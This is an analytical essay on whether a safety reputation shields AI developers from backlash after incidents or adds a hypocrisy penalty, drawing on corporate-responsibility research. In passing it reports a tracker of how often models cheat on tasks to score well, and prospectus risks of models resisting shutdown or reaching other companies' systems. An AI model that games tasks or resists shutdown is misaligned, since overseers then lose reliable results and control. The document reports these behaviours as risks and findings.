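# Does a safety reputation protect AI developers after incidents, or make the backlash worse?

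## Safety branding and the developers compared

The companies that build the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok compete on price and ability. Some also compete on caution, telling customers, recruits and governments that they take the risks of AI more seriously than their rivals do. The companies' products have been involved in a growing number of harmful events, including suicides that families blame on chatbots and sexualised images of real people, some of them minors.

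Research on corporate reputation gives two opposite predictions for what happens when a careful company's product does harm. One is that goodwill earned beforehand reduces the blame and losses that follow, an effect known as reputational insurance. The other is that the company suffers a hypocrisy penalty, meaning extra blame or loss because its conduct contradicts its claims, beyond what a company without such claims would suffer. The answer also matters outside these companies because it affects whether developers have a reason to earn a good reputation. They do if it protects them. But if breaking promises does them more harm than never making them, they have a reason for strategic silence, which means withholding or dropping true claims of good conduct to avoid scrutiny or a charge of hypocrisy.

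Safety branding is a developer's public presentation of itself as more careful about AI risk than its rivals, in its mission, policies, advertising and executives' statements. Safety reputation is what a particular audience believes about how careful the developer is, accurately or not, so a developer can have different reputations with different audiences. A civil servant may think well of a developer after reading its safety framework (its published policy on how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them). A parent who has read one news story about a chatbot and a suicide may think badly of the same company, and many customers may have no view.

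A developer's safety reputation can differ from its safety branding because people never hear the company's claims, don't believe them, or form opinions from things it never advertised. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues", and a record like that affects a company's reputation in AI whatever its AI policies contain. Both branding and reputation can also differ from conduct, which outsiders see only in part.

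### What the six developers say

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the most explicit safety branding of the six, and it dates from the company's founding. All seven co-founders had worked at OpenAI before they started the firm in 2021, and they say they left to build a safety-first company from the ground up, according to a 2023 Vox profile. They also built this claim into the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some protection against shareholders who might sue over lost profit. It also designed a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in the company and would in time elect and remove three of its five directors. The same profile described a leaked pitch deck in which Anthropic sought up to $5 billion for models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anthropic answered that safety research needs experiments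 on the most advanced models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. Vox noted that this argument could seem rather self-serving. Material for a charge of hypocrisy was therefore public long before most of the incidents.

OpenAI made its promise earlier than Anthropic and in broader terms. It was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "benefits all of humanity". Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, found that the company's website presents safety as core to that mission. OpenAI only implies a comparison with its rivals, whereas Anthropic's founders made one by leaving OpenAI.

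Google prefers the word "responsibility". It publishes a set of AI Principles and a yearly progress report on responsible AI, and it describes its approach as bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google is a large, established firm, and these assurances appear alongside a great deal of advertising for its other products. According to the Future of Life Institute reviewers, Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, speaks publicly about AI risk in stronger terms than the parent company's lobbying would suggest.

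Meta has a published safety framework and in July 2023 was among the first companies to make voluntary AI commitments to the White House, but it has never marketed itself mainly on caution. The reviewers described a weak disclosure record and an adversarial stance toward safety regulation, though they noted some change in attitude after a leadership reshuffle.

xAI, the company behind Grok, says "We build AI specifically to advance human comprehension and capabilities", which is a promise about usefulness. Aaronson and Moreno found no discussion of responsible AI on its website, though the company did sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It is harder to place than it looks, because its founder, Elon Musk, personally supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Executives' statements count as branding, so xAI has a little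 of it, and the reviewers remarked on the gap between what Musk says and what the company does.

Character.AI lets users talk with invented characters. Its product is a companion chatbot, meaning one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. The company did not sign the White House commitments, and neither the Index panel nor Aaronson and Moreno assessed it. Its placement at the low end of safety branding, near xAI, is a judgement based on the kind of product it sells, and is less certain than the placement of the other five developers.

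### Outside measures

Outsiders should check what companies say about themselves, preferably with a measure that does not depend on how the public reacted to a scandal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most transparent such check. It covers the eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onward, including ones on testing models before release and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The researchers split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

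OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic at 80.0%, Google at 76.7% and Meta at 66.7%; the average was 53.3%. Each of the 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points, so OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, and Anthropic leads Google by one. The scorers disagreed by much more than that. The gap between these three companies and Meta is more reliable. Meta scored zero on the security of model weights.

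In this scoring, a point means that the company had published enough to show that it met the indicator, and a zero means only that the researchers found no such document. They used the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They also credited constructive steps even where other conduct pointed the opposite way. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The percentages therefore measure disclosure. This limitation matters less here because disclosure is much of what a well-informed outsider can use to judge a company.

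Aaronson and Moreno, at George Washington University, tried to examine developers' conduct more directly. They compared the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek with their technical documents, and asked each company's chatbot five questions about how it was trained to respect user rights, fairness and democratic values. Google looked the most committed of the four. No company explained on its website how its principles shaped its chatbot's design, or named anyone accountable when something went wrong.

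Parts of the method are weak. In the technical reports of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the researchers counted 391 uses of words associated with responsible AI among roughly 97,900 words. They give the share as .004%, as does George Washington University's press release, *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), but the correct figure is 0.4%. They also counted "responsiveness" as a form of "responsible" and "account" as a form of "accountability". The chatbots' answers are even weaker evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own training. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the answers still reflect training priorities. These problems don't affect the comparison of the websites, which anyone can repeat.

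A second study by Aaronson and Moreno, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), narrowed the question to the welfare of individual users. In a December 2025 search, they found self-harm policies at Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek but none at xAI. xAI's technical documents focused on preventing severe, large-scale harm and had little detail about protecting individual users. Neither study covered Anthropic, Meta or Character.AI.

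The broadest and most recent measure is the Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights. Each company's overall grade is the average of its domain grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

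| Developer | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | Safety Index, overall (July 2026) | Index: information sharing | Index: current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | B- | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 76.7% | C (2.01) | B- | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- |
| xAI | not a signatory | F (0.65) | D | F |
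| Character.AI | not a signatory | not graded | not graded | not graded |

The two rankings agree on the top three and on Meta's place below them, but they are not independent. The Index panel also worked mainly from public documents, and companies with large policy departments produce more of those. The institute says it wants to create reputational pressure, and one of its indicators is whether a company answered its survey. Five of the nine companies answered, and xAI, for the first time, did not.

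The 2026 edition of the Index also added an indicator for major safety incidents to its current harms domain, and xAI's F in that domain rests partly on reports that Grok produced sexual images of minors. Using that F to explain the public's reaction to Grok would therefore be circular. For events in 2025 and 2026, the White House scoring is the better baseline because its evidence predates them.

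One reviewer raised the charge of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The panel found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. It did not make that criticism of Anthropic, but it did criticize the company's military work and its weakened pledge to pause development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges. When the Index came out, Axios ran its story under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and reported Anthropic's first place in the body. Someone who read only the headline would have formed a different impression of Anthropic than the scorecard gives.

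Two further measures suggest that a company can deserve a good reputation for one aspect of carefulness and a poor one for another. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose about their main models, gave xAI 14 points out of 100, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, tested how often models cheat to score well on a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads.

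### What a fair comparison needs

An incident is a publicly known event in which an AI system, or the company that runs it, caused or nearly caused harm. Leniency means a milder reaction than a company with a weaker safety reputation would have met for a comparable incident, and the hypocrisy penalty means a harsher one. Nobody can observe the same incident happening to the same company with a different reputation, so the next best thing is to compare a pair of similar incidents at developers with different reputations, judged by the same audience. The outcome must also be chosen in advance, because news coverage, public opinion, sales, lawsuits and official action can all move in different directions after one event, and a writer who chooses among them afterwards can support either theory.

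Even a perfect pair would leave something hidden. Let D be the difference between the reaction to the developer with the stronger safety reputation and the reaction to the other one. Then

D = H − I + C

where H is the blame that the contradiction adds, I is the blame that goodwill removes, and C is the effect of every other difference between the two cases. If C were zero, the comparison would still reveal only H − I. Two strong effects that cancel look exactly like two effects that do not exist.

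In practice C is far from zero. Large companies attract reporters and plaintiffs whatever they have said about safety; Google, for example, has faced lawsuits over Character.AI's chatbots. Size can also hide commercial damage, since a few lost chatbot subscriptions would hardly affect the sales of a company that earns most of its money from advertising. More users mean more chances for something to go wrong, so at the same failure rate, a chatbot with ten times the conversations will have ten times the incidents. The type of product affects both what can go wrong and who sees it. Lonely people often turn to companion chatbots but seldom to coding tools, and images that Grok posts on a social network are public at once, while a private conversation stays private until somebody releases it. Severity matters too, because reactions to a death and to an offensive answer differ so much that the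 difference can swamp any effect of reputation.

The effect of politics is harder to isolate. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. In June the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. An OpenAI model later faced similar restrictions. An outsider cannot tell from the order alone how much it was a response to the model and how much to the dispute with the Pentagon.

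Who disclosed the incident is the most difficult confounder because it is tied to safety reputation itself. A developer that presents itself as careful will probably publish more about its own failures, so more of its incidents become known, and the public learns of them in the developer's words rather than through a lawsuit or newspaper investigation. If reputation affects the backlash partly through disclosure, comparing only incidents that came to light in the same way would remove part of that effect along with the distortion. Statistical adjustment can't separate the confounders either, because there are only six developers and at least six confounders. The evidence has to come from examining closely matched pairs of cases one at a time.

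Domain match, meaning whether an incident falls in the area where the company claimed to be good, also helps to tell the two theories apart. Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophes such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, while many of the lawsuits concern distressed people in private conversations. A developer that promised to guard against catastrophes has not clearly broken that promise by failing to protect a distressed user, though a bereaved family or a jury may read the promise more broadly.

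## The case for leniency: reputation as insurance

According to the insurance argument, good deeds earn a company goodwill. When something later goes wrong, that goodwill leads people to put the event down to bad luck rather than bad character. They therefore blame the company less, so it loses fewer customers and attracts less attention from regulators and courts.

Most of the evidence comes from research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), a loose term for what companies do for society beyond what the law requires, such as giving to charity or refusing to buy from abusive suppliers. Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, treat CSR spending as a premium that companies pay to insure themselves, since they see no obvious market for insurance against a ruined reputation. In an ordinary year the premium is pure cost. They compare studies that find low returns on CSR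 to a study of San Francisco earthquake insurance over ten quiet years, which would conclude that the insurance was a terrible investment. On this view, safety work that wins a developer no customers in a normal year may still be worth the money, depending on what happens after an incident.

### Earning goodwill

Safety work earns goodwill only if people know about it and think well of the motive. *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?* (Shiu and Yang, 2016) summarizes Paul Godfrey's 2005 theory that people give a company moral credit for an act when they regard it as altruistic, or at least not completely self-serving. That bar is fairly low, since an AI developer can profit from its safety work and still earn credit as long as its audience thinks profit isn't the only reason for it.

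Some good deeds are a poor guide to motive, though. Minor and Morgan point out that a badly run company can copy a visible good deed, such as a donation, and publicize it. The work of avoiding harm, such as investigating suppliers and turning down the cheapest one, is harder to copy, but outsiders rarely notice it and its cost never appears in the accounts. AI developers have the same difficulty. Anyone can read a published safety paper, but often only staff know about a model that the company delayed or decided not to build.

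Well-informed people may also see a developer's safety claims as advertising. In the stock market prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the founders repeated their safety-first account of why they started the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would slow its development only if the whole industry did. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a long-standing concern, a critic argues that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal guardrails do. People like these are among the most likely to have read Anthropic's policies,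 so the company can't count on goodwill even from those who know its claims best.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the first day of trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to make sure its systems were safe and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Such a pledge is easy to make, and it would be better evidence of motive after the company had visibly given something up to keep it.

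### Bad luck or bad management

Minor and Morgan place incidents on a scale from bad luck to bad management. In 2007 Mattel recalled toys with high levels of lead in their paint. The long-run cost depended on whether people blamed negligent supervision of its Chinese suppliers or saw an honest mistake that a careful company could make. Investors make this judgement because they want to know whether the event will happen again. Regulators make it because they have limited staff and must choose whom to pursue. A good reputation makes both groups more likely to see an incident as bad luck. It doesn't help after a flood, which nobody would have blamed on the company anyway.

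For an AI developer, then, reputation can help only when the cause of an incident is uncertain enough for people to disagree about it. Many AI incidents meet this condition because developers often cannot fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, so a company may truthfully say that it did not foresee the answer.

But careful developers publish lists of what might go wrong, and a company will struggle to blame bad luck for a failure it described in advance. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including models that resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long risk sections are common in such filings, an expert on listings told CBS News, so readers may discount them. A safety framework will be harder to discount because it deals with particular dangers.

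The same foresight can also work in a company's favour if people take it as vigilance. Minor and Morgan illustrate this with two makers of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. When Boston Scientific recalled a stent in 1998, its shares rose 5.54% more than market movements would predict, apparently because investors thought it had acted quickly. By its next recall, in 1999, the company had a black mark for its product conduct, and its shares fell 5.66%. After a recall in 2004 they fell 18.9%. Its rival Guidant, which had a better record by then, gained 3.1% after a recall in 2003. But Guidant had lost 6.5% after a recall in 2001, when its record was much like Boston Scientific's in 1998. Minor and Morgan offer the case only as an illustration, and that exception is too large for it to serve as more than that.

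### How much goodwill lowers blame

People may give a company they know nothing about the same benefit of the doubt as a well-regarded one. *Corporate Social Responsibility as Reputation Insurance* (Peloza, 2005) describes a study by Klein and Dawar of how consumers assigned blame for a product failure. Consumers blamed companies with good and neutral CSR records about equally, and blamed only those with poor records more.

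If Klein and Dawar's result holds for AI developers, a reputation for care protects a developer no better than having no reputation at all. xAI could then face a harsher reaction than Anthropic because people think badly of xAI, without anyone giving Anthropic credit for being careful. Comparing only those two would make it look as though Anthropic's reputation had protected it, so a test also needs a third developer about which the audience has no strong opinion. Developers would also have a reason to avoid a bad name but little reason to earn a good one.

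Managers tend to believe that goodwill protects them. Peloza interviewed fifteen managers at nine companies. One, at an energy company that pipes dangerous fluids, said that a company could make mistakes because it had a solid reputation behind it. Another recalled that a town had supported their company in the press when it closed a plant there, and credited the company's years of donations to local causes. This is weak evidence. All nine companies had generally good reputations, and a local charity had identified them as experienced in corporate social responsibility, so the interviews cannot show how a company without goodwill would have fared.

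The people who judged the company after the plant closure were the people it had helped. An AI developer would usually lack that advantage, because the benefits of safety work are spread thinly across the public, and when the work succeeds, nothing happens. A juror or a bereaved parent may never have noticed any benefit from a developer's tests for biological weapons. The argument only works if the people who assign blame feel goodwill toward the developer.

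### From blame to losses

Researchers usually measure the losses with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the event and call the difference between the actual and estimated movement the abnormal return. Minor and Morgan collected 184 product recalls by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2006 and measured the abnormal return over the day before and the day of each announcement. They sorted the companies by ratings from KLD, a firm that scores good and harmful social conduct separately, so a company can have both.

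| Company's record | Recalls | Average abnormal return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deeds, no harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97% |
| Neither | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63% |
| Harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86% |
| Good deeds and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97% |

For a company worth $20 billion, the difference between the best and the worst group is about $720 million. However, the groups are small and their returns vary a lot. Companies with good deeds and no harm did 1.6 percentage points better than companies with neither, but the standard error of that gap, calculated from the table, is about 0.9 points, so it could plausibly be chance. Among companies with a record of harm, those that also did good deeds fared 1.6 points worse, with a standard error of about 1.8. Minor and Morgan think investors saw those good deeds as an attempt to cover up the harm, which is close to the idea of a hypocrisy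 penalty, but their data are too noisy to establish it. They also acknowledge that share prices reflect both damage to reputation and the cost of compensating people.

Share prices don't work as a measure for most AI incidents. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026, so they had no market price during that summer's incidents. The shares rose more than 34% on the first day. Investors may have forgiven the company, never cared about the incidents, or simply wanted to own shares in an AI developer, and without an earlier price we can't tell which. Tests on AI developers have to use other outcomes, such as lost contracts, cancelled subscriptions, lawsuits and official action.

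Some losses would also follow even if people barely blamed the developer. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst listed ways misbehaving AI systems could hurt investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among corporate customers. Goodwill might soften a regulator or a jury, but it doesn't lower security costs. Anthropic's prospectus also lists the risk that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, Boston 25 News reported. Goodwill toward one developer would do little to protect it from rules that apply to the whole industry.

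### After the first incident

A good reputation might not protect a company a second time, which matters because several developers had more than one incident with AI agents in 2026. Shiu and Yang studied 1,384 bad news events at 399 large American companies between 2000 and 2008, which they found by searching the *Wall Street Journal* for words such as "lawsuits", "fraud" and "pollution". They rated each company's corporate social responsibility against its industry's average, both in the current year and over the previous three years, giving the latest of those three the most weight. Share prices fell less around the event at companies with better long-term ratings, but the current year's rating had no statistically significant effect.

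They then separated each company's first event from its later ones and concluded that the protection disappeared at the second, which they call a "credibility cliff". The estimates don't show a cliff very clearly. For the cumulative return over the days around the event, the coefficient on long-term CSR was 0.0077 at the first event (standard error 0.0035), 0.0058 at the second (standard error 0.0042) and 0.0024 at the fourth. The first coefficient is statistically significant by the usual test and the second isn't, but the difference between them is much smaller than its margin of error. A gradual decline fits these numbers at least as well as a sudden drop. The companies also differ from one event to the next, because only those with repeated bad news appear in the later groups.

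Shiu and Yang say that their results do not establish cause, and in the full sample their models explain less than 4% of the variation in returns. Taken at face value, though, the results imply that Anthropic has existed long enough to build the kind of record that protected companies. They also imply that a developer could use up its protection on a dispute unrelated to AI safety, because the study counted many kinds of lawsuits and fines.

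### A gift to society or a better product

Whether safety work protects a developer after an incident may depend on who benefits from it. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) is an event study of 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies from 1993 to 2003. In that sample, CSR aimed at society at large, or at groups outside a company's main business relationships, gave shareholders insurance-like protection, but CSR aimed at trading partners gave none. One explanation, from Godfrey's earlier theory, is that treating customers well is good business, so people learn little about a company's character from it.

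AI safety work includes both kinds. Anthropic's $200 million commitment to work with governments on how economies and society are changing, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, resembles a gift. It also runs private bug bounty programs, in which outsiders look for flaws in its models and systems. A software company with no safety mission might do the same to protect its customers.

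The safeguards inside a model are harder to classify. When Claude refuses to help with a cyberattack, the customer gets a more restricted product, and the people who benefit are potential victims who may never use Claude. Under Godfrey and colleagues' distinction, this is closer to a gift, even though the company delivers it through the product, and so is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A policy for responding to a user who talks about self-harm protects the customer, so it is closer to product quality. Only gifts earned protection in the study, and that category includes most of the work in safety frameworks but little of the work that protects chatbot users.

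The effect depends on how the audience sees the safety work, and investors have reason to see all of it as product quality. Anthropic's prospectus warns that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and Morningstar's analyst called safety central to the brand. A corporate customer who pays for a dependable model has no particular reason to feel grateful for it, but an official who believes that Anthropic bears costs its rivals avoid might well feel grateful.

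If people see safety work as a gift, they credit the company's character, and that goodwill should soften their reaction to many kinds of incident, including ones that have little to do with AI risk. If they see it as product quality, then based on Godfrey and colleagues' result, it should offer no protection. The incident may even do extra damage by showing that the product is worse than customers thought. Toyota built its business on reliability, and Minor and Morgan note that after allegations of faulty accelerators, even its models outside the recalls lost resale value, with a predicted eventual fall of 4 to 5%. A chatbot sold as the safe choice could lose value in the same way after harming a user.

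In Minor and Morgan's own data, companies with no record of harm lost slightly less after recalls than companies with one, which is weak evidence in the other direction. The two studies may be compatible because they cover different events. After a recall, investors mainly want to know whether the product will fail again, and past care is good evidence about that. After a lawsuit or a fine, people judge the company's conduct more broadly. This explanation is a conjecture, but it can be checked against AI incidents. If it is right, a developer's record of careful testing should help it most when a model malfunctions, and its public-interest work should help most in disputes over copyright, contracts or customer data.

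## The case for a hypocrisy penalty

A company that claims to be careful also gives people a standard to judge it by. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, reviewed the psychology research and concluded that people sometimes, but not always, judge a hypocrite as more immoral than an ordinary wrongdoer. The question is difficult partly because critics use "hypocrisy" for at least four different complaints.

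### Four complaints that sound alike

The simplest complaint is that a company failed to meet someone's expectations. Suppose a parent lets her fourteen-year-old use a chatbot because she trusts the company's other products, and the chatbot describes ways to self-harm. The company never said the chatbot was suitable for teenagers. She may be angrier than if she had distrusted the company from the start, but the company hasn't contradicted any claim it made, so her extra anger is not a hypocrisy penalty in the strict sense.

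A company can clearly break a promise only if the promise is specific. In the White House commitments, companies said their public reports should include the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) used to judge whether a model was fit for release. A signatory that released a model and kept those results secret would break its promise even if the model never hurt anyone. Other commitments are much looser, such as the one "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" in the text that Wang and colleagues scored. A company could dismiss half its safety staff and still deny breaking that commitment.

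A company sends a false signal of virtue when it gets unearned credit for being careful. Suppose a developer criticizes a rival for releasing a model without safety tests, and is later found to have skipped the same tests. Even if it never promised to run them, its criticism led people to believe it had.

Plain inconsistency is the mildest of the four. A developer might say that its chatbot should refuse all talk of suicide, then a year later, on clinicians' advice, allow supportive conversations and explain why. Its conduct no longer matches its earlier statement, but few people would call the change a moral failing.

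Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, explain why people condemn some mismatches between words and deeds but not others. In their model, an audience has to notice the mismatch and then interpret it as a claim to a moral benefit that the speaker doesn't deserve, such as trust, admiration or the right to judge others. The speaker may be sincere. In one experiment they cite, 75% of students thought it hypocritical for a tattooed parent to forbid her daughter to get a tattoo, though few would doubt that the parent meant it. So a developer whose staff sincerely worry about AI risk can still look hypocritical.

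The best evidence that people dislike hypocrites more for their false signals than for their inconsistency comes from five experiments in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017). In the first, 619 people read about characters such as a student who might have cheated on an exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the bad behaviour, but only when they didn't know how that character had behaved. In a later experiment, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning it than of someone who did it and directly denied it.

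The researchers then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Admitting to a different fault of equal seriousness didn't help. If this applies to companies, a developer that says its tests miss some dangerous behaviour should face less backlash when that happens. A general admission that AI is risky would do little to help a developer caught hiding a data breach. However, the scenarios involved athletes, students and colleagues, and a candid warning may matter less to someone whose child has died.

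### From a claim to a harsher judgment

Management researchers explain the penalty with expectancy violations theory. When a developer claims to be careful, people expect better conduct from it than from its rivals. An incident then surprises them, and they look for an explanation. Bad luck is a weak excuse for a danger the company said it understood, so they conclude that the company was insincere or less competent than it claimed. They blame it more than they would a company that had promised nothing.

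Some evidence supports the step about surprise. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes experiments in which people who reversed a moral stance seemed less hypocritical when participants had reason to expect the change. People who acted against a belief also seemed more hypocritical if they had expressed it confidently. A developer that hedges its safety claims should therefore lose less when it fails.

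People who never believed a developer's safety claims have no raised expectations to disappoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes growing public scepticism about safety-washing and argues that outside audits would make companies' claims more credible. If the hypocrisy theory is right, a credible audit would expose the developer to a larger backlash, because more people would have believed its claims before the incident. The audit could also protect the developer afterwards by providing evidence that its claims had substance.

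A hypocrisy penalty also requires people to see a contradiction between a developer's words and its actions, and they tend to see one when it suits them. Effron and colleagues suggest that they do this by choosing how broadly to read the words. A developer's critics and defenders can therefore disagree about whether a promise to prevent catastrophes also covered protecting a distressed teenager.

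Allies are also more forgiving in some experiments. In two studies with 962 participants, *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* compared people who did the same environmental damage but had either spoken out for climate protection or said nothing. Participants put more blame on those who had spoken out. The penalty was smaller among strong supporters of climate policy and when the hypocrite was on the participant's own political side. By analogy, people who want more caution about AI might forgive a safety-branded developer more readily than its opponents would. But some of Anthropic's sharpest critics come from communities that care a great deal about AI risk, so the analogy may not hold for them.

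How a company justifies its safety claims also matters. Effron and colleagues cite experiments in which political leaders who changed position seemed more hypocritical if they had defended their original position on moral rather than economic grounds. The insurance strategy works best when people see safety work as a gift to society, but the moral language that encourages this view also makes a later failure look like hypocrisy. A developer that described safety only as product quality would earn less goodwill but would also look less hypocritical after a failure.

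Effron and colleagues also cite a study in which companies seemed more hypocritical when they had a responsibility policy and then broke it than when they misbehaved first and adopted the policy afterwards. A developer that publishes strict rules for teenage users after a scandal may therefore seem less hypocritical than one founded on safety, whose commitments came before any scandal.

Another objection is that people sometimes reward speakers who fail to live up to their claims. *When hypocrisy is rewarded* (2021) reports that people gave more trust and political support to someone who said it is never acceptable to lie, and then lied, than to someone who said lying is sometimes acceptable and acted accordingly. If the same applied to AI, a developer might do better with an absolute promise that it breaks than with a modest one that it keeps. It may not apply, because the experiments concerned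 honesty, and most people know that they tell small lies themselves, while few know how often to expect a developer to break a safety promise.

### Evidence from corporate misconduct

Only one of the main company studies measured what companies had claimed about themselves. *Virtue Rhetoric in Investor Communications* (Zachary, Connelly and colleagues, *Journal of Management*, 2023) examined unethical events at S&P 500 companies over 12 years and the language of virtue in the companies' annual letters to shareholders. Investors reacted more negatively to misconduct at companies that had previously claimed to be virtuous.

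South Carolina Public Radio's *A Clemson study shows little tolerance for companies betraying their virtue* (2023) reported that companies that investors saw as hypocritical lost an average of about half a billion dollars in value within days. That figure is the total loss, so the part due to hypocrisy must be smaller. Companies that write virtuous letters may also differ from others in ways that affect how investors react.

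The penalty was weaker at companies with high expected future value. Two of the researchers made a stronger claim to the public, saying that a company expected to make lots of money faces "little or no penalty for unethical behavior". The exception could cover most leading AI developers, since investors value them largely for what they might earn later. So investors may not punish hypocrisy at these companies, even if they punish it in general.

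The other studies measured a company's record of responsible conduct, so they are closer to testing disappointed expectations than broken claims. SDA Bocconi's *CSR and market reactions to adverse events* describes a study of 1,165 announcements by 815 listed companies in the United States, from 2005 to 2016, that their past accounts contained a material error. The error was inadvertent in 1,022 cases and fraudulent in 143. Over the three days after each announcement, share prices of companies with better responsibility records fell less than those of other companies if the error was inadvertent, but more if it was fraud.

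This fits the insurance theory's distinction between bad luck and bad management, and suggests that the same reputation can help or hurt depending on the cause. For an AI developer, releasing a model that behaves in a way its tests missed is more like an honest error, while hiding test results is more like fraud. The researchers conclude that fraud exposes a company's responsibility as fake. But a company can cheat on its accounts and still treat its workers well, so the fraud may only show that investors trusted the managers too much.

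They also offer a less alarming explanation for the penalty. A good record adds a premium to the share price, and fraud removes it. Suppose one company is worth $110 because of its reputation, and an otherwise identical one without that reputation is worth $100. After the same fraud, both are worth $90. The first has lost twice as much, but it is no worse off than the second, and it had the premium before the fraud. A company would have a reason to avoid earning a reputation only if the fraud left it worth less than a company that never had one.

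*Shame on who?* (Nardella, Brammer and Surdu, 2020, *British Journal of Management*) has the same ambiguity because it measures changes in reputation. It uses *Fortune* magazine's yearly survey, in which executives, directors and financial analysts score companies from 0 to 10. The sample covers 1,518 company-years (each is one company observed for one year), with scores from 2005 to 2012. The study sorts companies into quarters by an independent rating of their social performance.

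Irresponsible events by themselves didn't lower reputations. Each court finding against a company was associated with a reputation fall of about 0.32 points among the quarter of companies with the best records, compared with 0.12 for all companies, a result that was only weakly significant. When the finding involved harm to vulnerable people, such as children, the best quarter's fall was 0.47 points. Companies in the worst quarter lost 0.65 points for harming vulnerable people even without a court finding.

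These results suggest that an AI developer with a poor record could lose reputation as soon as people believe its chatbot harmed a child, while one with a good record might keep the benefit of the doubt until a court rules. A developer with a good record could then preserve much of its reputation by settling lawsuits, since a settlement usually ends a case without a finding of fault. But the people surveyed were business insiders, whose judgments may differ from those of parents or voters. Oddly, among the companies with the best records, heavier and angrier press coverage went with slightly higher reputations. Nardella and colleagues suggest that some evaluators defend a company they think the press is treating unfairly, but the reputation measure may also partly reflect fame.

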